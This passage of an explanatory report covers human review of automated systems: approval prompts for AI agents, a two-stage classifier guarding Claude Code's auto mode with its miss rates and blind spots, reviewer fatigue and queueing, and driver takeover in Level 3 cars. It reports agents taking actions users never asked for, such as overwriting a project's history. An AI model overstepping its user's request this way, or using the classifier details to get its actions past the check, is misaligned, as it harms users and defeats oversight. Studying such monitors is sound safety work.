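*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is an independent study useful for checking whether reviewers catch more bad actions when they get fewer prompts. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action. For another, a model let 8 harmless actions through and sent the other 10, including all 7 bad ones, to the participants for approval. The third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

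| | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| Model filters first | 10 | 53.9% |
| Rules set in advance | 10.9 | about 40% |

Filtering out nearly half the prompts didn't help people catch more bad actions. Eighteen prompts in about 11 minutes may be too few to tire anyone, and 7 of the 18 actions were bad, so nobody could get used to everything being fine. People might also have welcomed some of the actions. For example, 88% of those asked about every action approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. So the study suggests that a firm shouldn't expect much from shortening an already short queue, but it doesn't contradict the evidence on long queues.

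The rules did worst because people mostly chose "ask me" (114 of 140 rules). A rule reduces a reviewer's load only if it removes the need to ask them later, and these rules didn't. When asked, people approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw.

### A design that escalates after repeated blocks

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on three of Anthropic's plans on 14 August 2026. By November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), although a configuration for health data still starts with manual approval.

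The design starts with an allowlist of actions that need no check. It covers tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review and reverse them later. Everything else goes to the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to argue for approval.

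The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second runs only if the first flags an action, and it reasons through the same material before deciding. When an action is blocked, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and hands over to the user. If no user is present, it ends the process.

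Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. The first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, the first stage missed 6.6% and the two together missed 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two together could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 52 cases came from actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, so they don't include any that nobody noticed.

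What these rates mean for a person reading the flags depends on how common dangerous actions are. If a share *π* of actions is dangerous, the classifier flags a share *d* of those and a share *f* of the harmless ones, then

$$\text{share of flags that are real}=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Anthropic doesn't give a figure, so this one is an assumption. Out of 100,000 actions that reach the classifier, 100 are then dangerous:

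| | Dangerous actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 93 | 8,492 | 1.1% |
| Both stages | 83 | 400 | 17% |

A person reviewing the first-stage flags would find one real danger in every 92. To match the second stage, they would have to catch 89% of those dangers, which is hard to imagine when they are so rare. With both stages, about one in six blocked actions is dangerous, so a reviewer has some reason to look carefully. But the second stage also lets through ten dangerous actions that the first stage had caught.

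The 17% depends heavily on the assumed rate of dangerous actions. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, only 2% of the final blocks stop a dangerous action, compared with 68% if one in 100 is. A firm that installs the same classifier on an agent that takes dangerous actions less often will therefore see a higher proportion of false alarms among its blocks.

The rule of three or 20 blocks further reduces the user's load, because after a single false alarm Claude retries instead of interrupting the user. Three blocks in a row suggest that the agent has run into a real problem. If false blocks were independent, three in a row would occur about once in 16 million attempts, but a misunderstanding about one folder can cause several together, which makes the evidence weaker.

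The rule can't help with the 17% that the classifier allows, because nobody sees them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and the earlier argument for a fixed rule applies to those changes.

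### Counting the load that each case adds

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who tires. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to some capacity, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a floor of 20%. The test used 125 actions by coding agents, which an AI model had scored for risk. Escalating fewer than all of them let less danger through:

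| Reviews before tiring | Best share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything goes to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan chose the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, and acknowledges that the result follows from that choice. The actions were also deliberately hard, and two-thirds needed approval or blocking, so the percentages don't describe any real workplace. The simulation does show that when a reviewer's capacity is limited, the safest escalation rate can be well below 100%, and that a reviewer with more capacity should get more cases.

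The same thing happens in the invoice example if the accountants' error rate, *h*, rises with the number of invoices they review. Suppose that with *n* escalations a week it is

$$h(n)=0.02+0.00004\,n$$

Reviewers get 2% of invoices wrong when they have almost nothing to do and 6% wrong at 1,000 invoices a week. A review still costs $8 and a wrong payment $200. This firm's confidence scores are spread more smoothly than those in the earlier table, with 1,000 invoices a week scoring below 0.90 and 750 of those below 0.88.

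The earlier formula leaves out how each escalation affects the other reviews. A finance director who measures a 6% error rate at 1,000 reviews would get a threshold of 1 − 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.90. That threshold looks correct, because the software then escalates 1,000 invoices and the error rate stays at 6%. But one more escalation raises the error rate by 0.00004 on each of 1,000 reviews, which adds 0.04 mistakes, or $8. Escalating an invoice therefore costs $28 ($8 for the review, $12 for the accountant's possible mistake on that invoice, and $8 for extra mistakes on the rest), while paying it without review at 0.90 confidence costs only $20.

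To count the extra load, the firm needs one more term. If *h′* is the amount by which one more case raises the error rate, it should escalate when

$$p<1-h(n)-n\,h'(n)-\frac{c}{L}$$

At 750 escalations, *h* is 0.05 and *n* times *h′* is 0.03, so the threshold is 1 − 0.05 − 0.03 − 0.04 = 0.88. Exactly 750 invoices fall below 0.88, so the numbers agree. If the 250 invoices between the two thresholds have an average confidence of 0.89, the weekly results for the 1,000 invoices are:

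| | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.88 |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices reviewed | 1,000 | 750 |
| Accountants' error rate | 6% | 5% |
| Mistakes, by accountants or software | 60 | 65 |
| Cost of reviews | $8,000 | $6,000 |
| Total cost | $20,000 | $19,000 |

Lowering the threshold saves $1,000 a week but allows five more mistakes. Raising it above 0.90 would increase both costs and mistakes. Suppose another 500 invoices lie between 0.90 and 0.94, with an average confidence of 0.92. The software would get 40 of them wrong, which with the accountants' 60 mistakes makes 100. If the firm escalated those 500 as well, it would pay $4,000 for the extra reviews, and the accountants' error rate would rise to 8%. They would then make 120 mistakes on the 1,500 invoices, 20 more than if the software had handled the extra 500.

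Measuring how fast the error rate climbs with workload is expensive. The firm would need to recheck about 1,900 decisions at each workload to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 4% error rate at 500 reviews a week from a 6% rate at 1,000. At $8 each, the rechecks would cost about $30,000, or 30 weeks of the saving. The firm would also have to vary the workload on purpose, because invoices may be harder in naturally busy weeks. A small firm might do better to assume that its reviewers make more errors when they are busier, lower the threshold slightly, and see whether planted test invoices show a difference.

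### Keeping reviewers alert

Some of the decline in attention is avoidable. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it, while urging people to be attentive had no effect. In a later experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, 30-second interruptions every five minutes also worked well. A break in the middle of the queue will therefore probably help accountants stay attentive, but a notice telling them to be vigilant is unlikely to do much.

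Feedback needs more care where errors are rare. Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every case whether they were right made them more reluctant to report a rare target. Nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce the effect, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. The only one that worked was a burst of cases with many targets and feedback, between longer runs without feedback, and it also led to more false alarms. Invoice reviewers could start a shift with 20 practice cases, half of them wrong, and be given the answers. Nobody has tested that on accountants, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn.

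*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating people between tasks, and between working with and without AI. It also recommends assigning reviews to people who have the relevant expertise and don't benefit from an approval. Reviewers without a stake are hard to find for coding agents, because the developer who reads the permission prompt is usually the person who wants the program finished, and each refusal delays it. An accountant who has no stake in whether a supplier gets paid today is in a better position to refuse a payment.

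### Queues and batches

Reviewers who stay accurate under load can still fall behind. If invoices arrive at random, review times vary and an accountant takes them in order, a standard queueing formula gives the average time from escalation to decision:

$$W=\frac{s}{1-u}$$

Here *s* is the average length of a review and *u* is the share of the accountant's time that reviews take up. With ten-minute reviews:

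| Share of time in use | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20 minutes |
| 80% | 50 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 95% | 3 hours 20 minutes |

Adding about 6% more invoices raises reviewer utilization from 90% to 95% and doubles the wait. As with errors, most of the harm falls on other cases. At 90%, one more escalation takes 100 minutes to clear and adds about 900 minutes in total to the others. If an invoice loses $2 of discount per day, those 900 minutes cost $1.25, which the firm can ignore. If the cases come from coding agents that sit idle until someone answers, the delay can easily cost more than the review.

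Sharing a queue shortens the wait. Five accountants with 40-hour weeks can handle 1,000 ten-minute reviews at 83% of capacity. If each has a separate queue, an invoice waits 50 minutes on average before anyone opens it. If all five draw from one queue, the wait is about seven minutes. This conflicts with sending each case to the person who judges it best, because a specialist needs a separate queue. A reasonable compromise is to reserve cases for specialists only where they are much better, as Maria is with foreign invoices, and let anyone take the rest.

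Batching saves the accountant from interruptions but delays the reviews. If escalations arrive at five an hour and the accountant reviews them in batches of 20, the average invoice waits almost two hours for its batch to fill. Reviewing the batch then takes over three hours, and attention usually begins to slip within half an hour. Smaller batches with breaks between them reduce both problems, and urgent cases can skip the batch. It may also help to mix the cases, because 20 similar invoices in a row quickly become familiar, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that reviewers under queue pressure may approve familiar actions quickly.

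An agent can also put several decisions into one plan and ask for approval once, which suits users who read plans more critically than commands. The approval must then cover only what the plan described. If the agent later finds that it needs to delete a folder the plan didn't mention, it must ask again.

A firm also needs to decide in advance what happens when the queue is full. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, treats having more cases than reviewers can handle as a reason to escalate to whoever is responsible for the system, because a signal that nobody reviews isn't being monitored. That person can add reviewers, lower the threshold for cases where a mistake would cost little, or stop the agent from starting new work. If waiting cases went ahead after a time limit, payments would go through unreviewed whenever there were too few accountants.

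A late approval can also be wrong. In *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, the software checks an action again under current conditions after a person approves it and before releasing it. If an invoice has waited two days for approval, the second check could find that another accountant has already paid it.

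## Giving an operator enough time to take control

An invoice can wait two days for a reviewer, but a car at 120 km/h travels 33 metres every second while its operator gets ready to drive. The car's designers have to decide how early to send the takeover request. To give 12 seconds' notice at this speed, the car has to assess the road 400 metres ahead, where its sensors provide less detail about a shape in the lane than they would at 200 metres. Some of those shapes will turn out to be harmless, so longer notice tends to mean more needless requests.

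### From the request to stable control

In this invented example, the person in the driving seat is watching a film on the dashboard screen when the car detects a broken-down lorry in its lane. The distances assume a steady 120 km/h.

| Seconds after the request | What happens | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The car detects the lorry and sounds the takeover request | 0 m |
| 0.7 | The driver's eyes reach the road | 23 m |
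| 1.5 | Their hands reach the wheel | 50 m |
| 2.5 | They make their first deliberate steering movement | 83 m |
| 6.5 | The car is steady in the next lane | 217 m |
| 10 | The car would have hit the lorry | 333 m |

The *takeover time* here is 2.5 seconds, from the request to the first deliberate input. The *time budget* is the 10 seconds before the collision, though the driver can't use all of it. Even braking hard (8 m/s²), the car needs about 70 metres to stop, so a driver who waits eight seconds to brake will hit the lorry.

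An operator can spend much of the takeover time moving their arms to the controls. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which drivers took longer to move their arms from another task to the controls than to notice and understand the request.

Researchers disagree about when takeover time ends. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) note that an international standard ends it at the start of manual driving. Some researchers count this as the moment the driver's hands are on the wheel or the driver presses a button. Others wait for a deliberate input, which they usually detect when the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10%. Liang and colleagues prefer the second definition because putting hands on the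 wheel is partly a reflex and takes about as long in easy situations as in hard ones. But a driver can turn the wheel 2 degrees without knowing what is in the next lane, so a short takeover time doesn't show that they understood the situation.

### What makes takeovers faster or slower

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants and collected 520 average takeover times. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72. The slowest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. To isolate causes, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same study:

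| Comparison | Change in average takeover time | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s | 6 or more |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s | 6 or more |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | 6 or more |
| A takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s | 6 or more |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s | 6 or more |
| Sound instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s | 4 or 5 |
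| Vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s | 4 or 5 |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert with no task | +1.19 s | 4 or 5 |
| Other traffic instead of none | +0.49 s | 4 or 5 |

Age made no clear difference, even in studies that compared people in their twenties with people around 70. Older drivers have slower reactions, but they may also be more cautious and get less absorbed in other activities.

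Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages. In an urgent situation with an audible request, a hands-free visual task and no other traffic to consider, the model gives a mean takeover time of 2.15 seconds. Holding a device raises this to 2.71 seconds, and having to consider other road users raises it to 2.58. The model works on a logarithmic scale, so the effects multiply. A driver who is holding a device and has to consider other road users would take about 3.2 seconds on average. At 120 km/h, the car would travel 36 metres further in that time than in the basic case.

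Drivers take longer to respond when they have a larger time budget. A driver with 20 seconds to spare can check the mirrors and adjust the seat before touching the controls, while a driver with four seconds has to grab the wheel. Several of the studies found fast responses that were dangerous, with harsh braking or steering, so minimising takeover time could make takeovers worse. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving drivers enough time, for example by building longer-range sensors, and preparing and training drivers to take over. They expect less from new kinds of takeover request.

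### How long should the time budget be?

Gold and colleagues (2013) tested budgets of five and seven seconds at 120 km/h. Drivers took 2.10 seconds on average with the shorter budget and 2.89 with the longer one. Seven seconds became a common choice in later experiments, but Liang and colleagues report that Gold's drivers understood the situation poorly even with that much time.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017) reviewed 25 studies and found an average budget of 6.37 seconds and an average takeover time of 2.96. As Zhang and colleagues summarise the review, these were the most common budgets:

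| Time budget | Average takeover time | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 1.86 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 1.95 s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 3.31 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 3.96 s |

Increasing the notice from three seconds to seven gives drivers four more seconds, but they use nearly half of the extra time before their first input. The rows come from different experiments, so the pattern is only approximate. It suggests that a designer who measures takeover times with three seconds of notice can't assume that adding four seconds will leave drivers with four seconds to spare.

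Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and express the budget as a sum:

$$\text{time budget}=\text{predicted takeover time}+\text{takeover buffer}$$

The *takeover buffer* is the extra time a designer allows for steering or braking safely and for errors in the prediction. Researchers in the experiments that Liang and colleagues list as examples suggested time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. Subtracting the takeover times leaves a mean buffer of 6.00 seconds, more than twice the mean takeover time of 2.65 seconds.

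That six-second figure depends heavily on which budgets the researchers chose to test. In eight of the 11 experiments, they recommended the longest budget they had tried or a longer one. Researchers who test only four and seven seconds can find that seven is better without learning whether it is enough. One study that recommended 15 seconds also raises the average, and without it the mean buffer falls to 5.3 seconds. An experiment that compared buffers of three, four, five and six seconds provides more direct evidence. Four seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below the limit the researchers had set in advance.

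Liang and colleagues conclude that outcomes improve as the time budget grows beyond the predicted takeover time, then get worse if it becomes too long. The evidence for the improvement is stronger than the evidence for the decline. Two of the studies they cite found that safety stopped improving much with long budgets, not that it got worse. The clearest danger of a long budget is that a driver who gets a request long before anything looks wrong may treat it as a false alarm and ignore it. Preferences also differ, and in one study older people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

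Adding a buffer to the predicted takeover time also allows a different budget for each takeover. If the car predicts two seconds for a driver who is watching the road and four for one who is holding a phone, a four-second buffer gives budgets of six and eight seconds. Liang and colleagues suspect that drivers who take longer to respond also need a bigger buffer, because tiredness or heavy traffic can both delay their first input and make the manoeuvre harder. In that case, eight seconds would be too little for the driver with the phone. The method also relies on predicting an individual driver's takeover time, which is difficult.

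The car can't always give the driver the intended notice, because a lorry may come into view only 333 metres ahead. But it can gain time by slowing down. If it brakes gently at 2 m/s² for five seconds, it drops from 120 to 84 km/h and reaches the lorry after 13.2 seconds instead of 10. Slowing down early is safer than waiting for the driver at full speed, and it does little harm if the takeover request turns out to be needless.

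### Why the average driver is a poor guide

Takeover times have a long tail on the slow side. A *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, has this shape. Suppose the median is 2.5 seconds and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.5. These figures are invented. The time that a given share of drivers stay within is then

$$T=2.5\,e^{0.5z}$$

where *z* is the matching point on the standard bell curve: 0 for 50% of drivers, 1.645 for 95% and 2.326 for 99%. The table adds a four-second buffer and converts the result to metres at 120 km/h:

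| | Takeover time | With a 4 s buffer | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2.5 s | 6.5 s | 217 m |
| Mean | 2.8 s | 6.8 s | 228 m |
| 95th percentile | 5.7 s | 9.7 s | 323 m |
| 99th percentile | 8.0 s | 12.0 s | 400 m |
| 99.9th percentile | 11.7 s | 15.7 s | 524 m |

If designers budget for the mean takeover time, the driver gets less than the intended four seconds in 40% of takeovers. With the popular seven-second budget, this happens in 36% of takeovers, and in 2% the driver hasn't touched the controls when the time runs out. Covering the 99th percentile instead of the mean requires the car's sensors to reach about 170 metres further.

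The assumed spread is realistic. In 14 studies that reported both figures, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean takeover time was typically 1.123 times the median, which is the ratio for a lognormal distribution with a spread of 0.48. But the spread differs between groups of drivers, from about 0.26 to 0.56 based on the means and standard deviations in the examples that Liang and colleagues tabulate. At a spread of 0.3, the 99th percentile would be five seconds instead of eight. Each group faced one kind of situation in an experiment, so the spread across all drivers, roads and times of day is probably larger.

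Percentiles might also exaggerate the time people need, because some of the slowest drivers in an experiment with a generous time budget weren't struggling; they just saw no reason to hurry. Designers should therefore measure the slowest responses under the time budget they plan to use. Even then, a curve fitted to data from alert volunteers won't account for a driver who has fallen asleep. Zhang and colleagues point out that crashes may come from takeover times beyond the 99.999th percentile, and decline to recommend a safe time budget from their data.

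### Simulators and real roads

Only five of the 129 studies in that analysis used a real car. Drivers in a simulator know they can't get hurt, which may make them slower to respond. Zhang and colleagues expect simulators to be more reliable for identifying what lengthens a takeover than for measuring how many seconds it takes.

The more realistic setups in their data gave a mean of 2.57 seconds, compared with 2.67 for the simplest simulators. This is only mildly reassuring, because the realistic group combines the five studies in real cars with 40 in moving simulators, so its mean is weak evidence about real driving.

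Data from real roads suggest shorter takeover times. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, in which the averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. They calculate an overall mean of 1.14 seconds, less than half the mean in the experiments. But manufacturers' reports usually come from test drivers, whose job is to watch the road and step in. If these did too, the mean is a better estimate for an attentive supervisor than for someone who has been watching a film for half an hour.

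Other features of the experiments make drivers look faster than they would be in ordinary use. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part under several conditions, and a second takeover is about a second quicker than the first. An owner whose car hasn't requested a takeover for three weeks has had no such practice. Researchers also leave out drivers who never respond, since those drivers have no takeover time to average.

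Small experiments can't reveal much about slow drivers. Many had about 20 participants, and there is an 82% chance that none of 20 takeovers falls in the slowest 1%. By the rule used earlier for error rates, a manufacturer would need 300 takeovers, none over eight seconds, to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are that slow. To show that fewer than one in 100,000 exceed some limit, it would need 300,000. Only cars already in use could supply that many, so the fallback action has to be good enough from the start to protect drivers who respond too late.

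### What UN Regulation 157 requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains the main international rules for Level 3 cars. It covers automated lane-keeping systems on roads with a physical barrier between directions and no pedestrians or cyclists. The original version, which took effect in January 2021, capped the speed at 60 km/h. The current version allows lane changes and speeds up to 130 km/h, as the Dutch vehicle authority RDW explains in *ALKS*.

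The regulation's term for a takeover request is a "transition demand". For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before the exit if the driver does nothing. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. The car must keep driving in the meantime, though it may slow down, and it must intensify the warning within four seconds.

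If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, its fallback action. It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting this. An emergency can still arise within those ten seconds. If an obstacle is only six seconds away, for example, the car has to deal with it, by emergency braking if necessary, whether or not the driver has responded. After a severe failure, such as a loss of power or brakes, the car may start the manoeuvre at once, and the regulation allows for the possibility that it may no longer meet all the other requirements.

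During the manoeuvre, the car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, aiming to decelerate at no more than 4 m/s². If it can change lanes by itself, it must use the safest stopping place it can reach, which might be the hard shoulder. Otherwise it stops in its own lane. At 120 km/h, the car travels 333 metres during a ten-second wait and another 139 metres while braking. For a planned event, it therefore has to send the demand at least 470 metres ahead, unless it slows down while it waits. At 60 km/h, about 200 metres is enough.

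The ten-second rule is a compromise between stopping for people who are merely slow and waiting for people who won't respond. Under the invented lognormal distribution, out of 100,000 requests:

| Manoeuvre begins after | Drivers who were about to respond | Distance covered before braking, at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 7 s | 1,974 | 233 m |
| 10 s | 278 | 333 m |
| 15 s | 17 | 500 m |

Starting too early does less harm than it appears from these numbers, because the driver can still take over while the car is slowing, which takes a further eight seconds from 120 km/h. Nearly all of the 278 would take over before the car stopped. But a car that stops in a live motorway lane is a hazard to everyone behind it. The British Department for Transport's *Safe Use of Automated Lane Keeping System (ALKS)* (2020) asked for views on how to give drivers an incentive to take back control, so that cars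 wouldn't end up stationary in a lane. Where there is a hard shoulder, a car that can reach it avoids much of this danger.

The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is able to respond. The car has to send a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It must also look for signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movements. If it doesn't find at least two kinds within 30 seconds, it warns the driver, and if the warning goes on for 15 seconds, it sends a transition demand. If the driver falls asleep, the warning could therefore take up to 30 seconds to start and the transition demand up to 45. The car would then normally wait at least ten seconds before beginning to stop.

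When a transition demand starts, the car has to switch off any film or game on its built-in screens. It cannot control a phone or a book, even though holding a device adds about 1.3 seconds to the average takeover. National traffic law would have to cover the use of phones and books.

A driver can end the automation before researchers would count the takeover as complete. During a transition demand, the car may hand over the steering once the driver is holding the wheel and looking at the road or the mirrors, even if the driver hasn't deliberately steered or braked. The regulation prevents the car from switching straight to another system that keeps steering, though the car may gradually reduce its corrective steering support. If a driver takes the wheel after 1.5 seconds and starts steering after 2.5, neither the driver nor the automation might therefore be fully in control for one second.

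### Level 3 cars in late 2026

Few people can buy a car that works this way. Regulation 157 allows countries to approve Level 3 cars, but each country also has to bring the rules into national law. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), only a few have done so, including Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic. BMW and Mercedes-Benz both sold some models with Level 3 systems, then dropped the systems from the latest versions. Stellantis shelved its programme in 2025.

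The main reasons given are cost and usefulness. S&P Global puts the feature's price at €6,000 to €7,000, and for years it worked only in good weather at up to 60 km/h on approved German motorways. Jacobs's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* reports that in the United States, Mercedes limited the system, Drive Pilot, to clear daylight and 40 mph on certain highways in California and Nevada. Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* reports that Jörg Burzer, the company's chief technology officer, now says the system came too early.

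Reports disagree about whether Mercedes will return to Level 3. Auto.cz describes a planned version for speeds up to 130 km/h but gives no date. *Mercedes était 'trop en avance' sur la conduite sans les mains* reports that the company intends to go straight to Level 4, which it doesn't expect to put in production cars until after 2030. For now, Mercedes is replacing Level 3 with a more capable Level 2 system, which will reach selected Californian owners in December 2026, according to Bierenkoven's *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech*. It works on far more roads, but the driver has to watch the road all the time.

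Fleetpoint's *BMW and Mercedes are pausing eyes-off Level 3 autonomy* lists the difficulty of a safe handover among the reasons for the pause, but names no source for it. Neither carmaker has said that takeovers went badly. The handover may still have contributed indirectly, because a low speed limit makes it much easier to give the driver enough notice. In ten seconds, a car travels 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h. The same limit confined the feature to traffic jams, where customers found it least worth paying for.

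China is moving cautiously in the other direction. It gave its first conditional Level 3 approvals in December 2025 and is working on a second batch, according to Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026). UA.News' *Volkswagen receives permit in China to test Level 3 system* reports that the first two models are a Changan limited to 50 km/h on certain expressways in Chongqing and an Arcfox limited to 80 km/h on three routes in Beijing. Changan expects mass production in 2027, according to Gasgoo's *Zhao Fei* (2026), and Volkswagen aims to deliver Level 3 cars in China in the second half of that year.

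A mandatory Chinese standard for Level 3 and Level 4 automated driving takes effect in July 2027. According to *Çin'in L3/L4 Otonom Sürüş Standardı Onaylandı*, it sets requirements for monitoring whether the driver takes over. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* describes strict minimum standards for the fallback manoeuvre.

### Remote assistance

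A driverless taxi has nobody in the driving seat, so it needs a different kind of handover. SAE International's standard uses the term *remote assistance* for information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless vehicle in a situation it can't manage. The vehicle still does all the driving, so the assistant is a reviewer rather than an operator. For example, a taxi might stop behind a delivery van and send the assistant a video image with the question "Is this van parked?" The assistant answers yes, and the taxi works out when it can safely pull round. In remote driving, by contrast, a distant person steers and brakes through a video link, and any delay in the link adds to their takeover time.

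With remote assistance, a slow answer usually delays the passengers and the traffic behind them, but it doesn't leave a moving car without a driver. This only works if the taxi can reach a safe state before it sends the question and stay there until the answer arrives. It can often stop on a city street at 30 km/h, but on a motorway at 120 km/h it would travel 333 metres during a ten-second wait, so it has to slow down, pull over or avoid the problem without help.

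The operator of the fleet then has a staffing problem like the one for invoices. Suppose 1,000 taxis each send a question every two hours on average, and each answer takes about 30 seconds. That is 500 questions an hour, or just over four assistants' worth of work. If the questions arrive at random and the time per answer varies, a standard queueing formula gives these waits before an assistant starts on a question:

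| Assistants on duty | Share of time in use | Average wait | Questions that wait over 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 22 seconds | 47% |
| 8 | 52% | 0.6 seconds | 2% |

The three extra assistants are idle much of the time, but they shorten the wait when many taxis need help at once. If a power cut knocks out a city's traffic lights and 200 taxis send a question at the same moment, eight assistants need about 12 minutes to answer them all, while five need 20. A taxi that stops in the middle of a junction could block an ambulance for that long, so the fleet also needs a fallback for when nobody answers, such as moving out of the junction before stopping or treating a dead traffic light as a stop sign.

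## Restoring the operator's understanding of the situation

A driver can have both hands on the wheel two seconds after a takeover request and still not have noticed the van in the next lane. This driver lacks what is usually called *situation awareness*. Endsley, in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft* (2000), divides it into three levels: perceiving the surroundings, understanding what they mean, and foreseeing what will happen next.

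Suppose a car hands over control as it approaches a broken-down lorry. At the first level, the driver sees the lorry ahead and the van in the mirror. At the second, they realise that the lorry isn't moving and the van is overtaking. At the third, they foresee that the van will be alongside in three seconds, so they have to brake instead of changing lanes. A driver who reaches only the first level may change lanes and hit the van, even if they steer smoothly.

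### Measuring awareness

The classic method of measuring an operator's understanding is to freeze a simulation without warning and ask questions about it, such as where the nearest car is and whether it is getting closer. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) used this method with 30 students who had to eliminate coloured boxes before they reached the centre of a screen. Two of the four ten-minute trials had three freezes each, at random moments. Researchers can check the answers against the simulation to score what people really know. But the freezes interrupt the task, each one captures only a moment, and the method can't be used on a real motorway.

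Eye tracking works continuously and on real roads, but a driver can look at a van without registering its speed. Avetisyan, Yang and Zhou (2024), in *Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving*, combined eye movements with heart rate, skin conductance and personal details for 44 people in a driving simulator. Their model's estimates correlated at 0.78 with the drivers' ratings of their own awareness, given every 30 seconds. The correlation is high, but self-ratings are the wrong target, because a driver who hasn't noticed the van has no reason to lower their rating. A carmaker could use eye tracking to detect that a driver isn't looking at the road, but it needs to ask questions with right answers to find out what the driver has understood.

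### Why automation erodes awareness

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Its main examples were industrial plants in which a computer ran the process and an operator stepped in when something went wrong. The operator then needs more skill than normal because the situation is unusual, but the automation has taken away the practice that maintains that skill.

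An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new output level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects repeatedly. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has spent months watching a screen may control the plant like a beginner. If they take over during a fault, they can't easily tell whether the plant's swings come from the fault or from their own corrections.

The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. People who ran plants by hand came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this. The automation may also have hidden the problem. If a pipe is slowly leaking, a controller can keep the pressure steady by pumping harder until the pump reaches its limit. The failure then looks sudden to the operator, even though it has been developing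 for an hour.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of this argument by automating a navigation task with an expert system, which is software that recommends decisions, and then making it fail. Lower awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and people who had kept more control over the task lost less awareness. They thought the most likely cause of the loss was the shift from working something out to passively receiving it. A person can approve a recommended route without comparing the alternatives, which they would have to do to choose one themselves. If Endsley and Kiris are right, a better screen can't fully replace taking part in the decision.

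### Does more automation make failures worse?

The *lumberjack effect* is the idea that more automation improves performance while the system works but makes people perform worse when it fails. The name comes from the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, describe a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that they and other researchers used to test this idea.

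The meta-analysis ranked the versions of the system in each experiment from least to most automated. It then measured how consistently each result rose or fell with that ranking, from +1 (always rose) to −1 (always fell):

| Result | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
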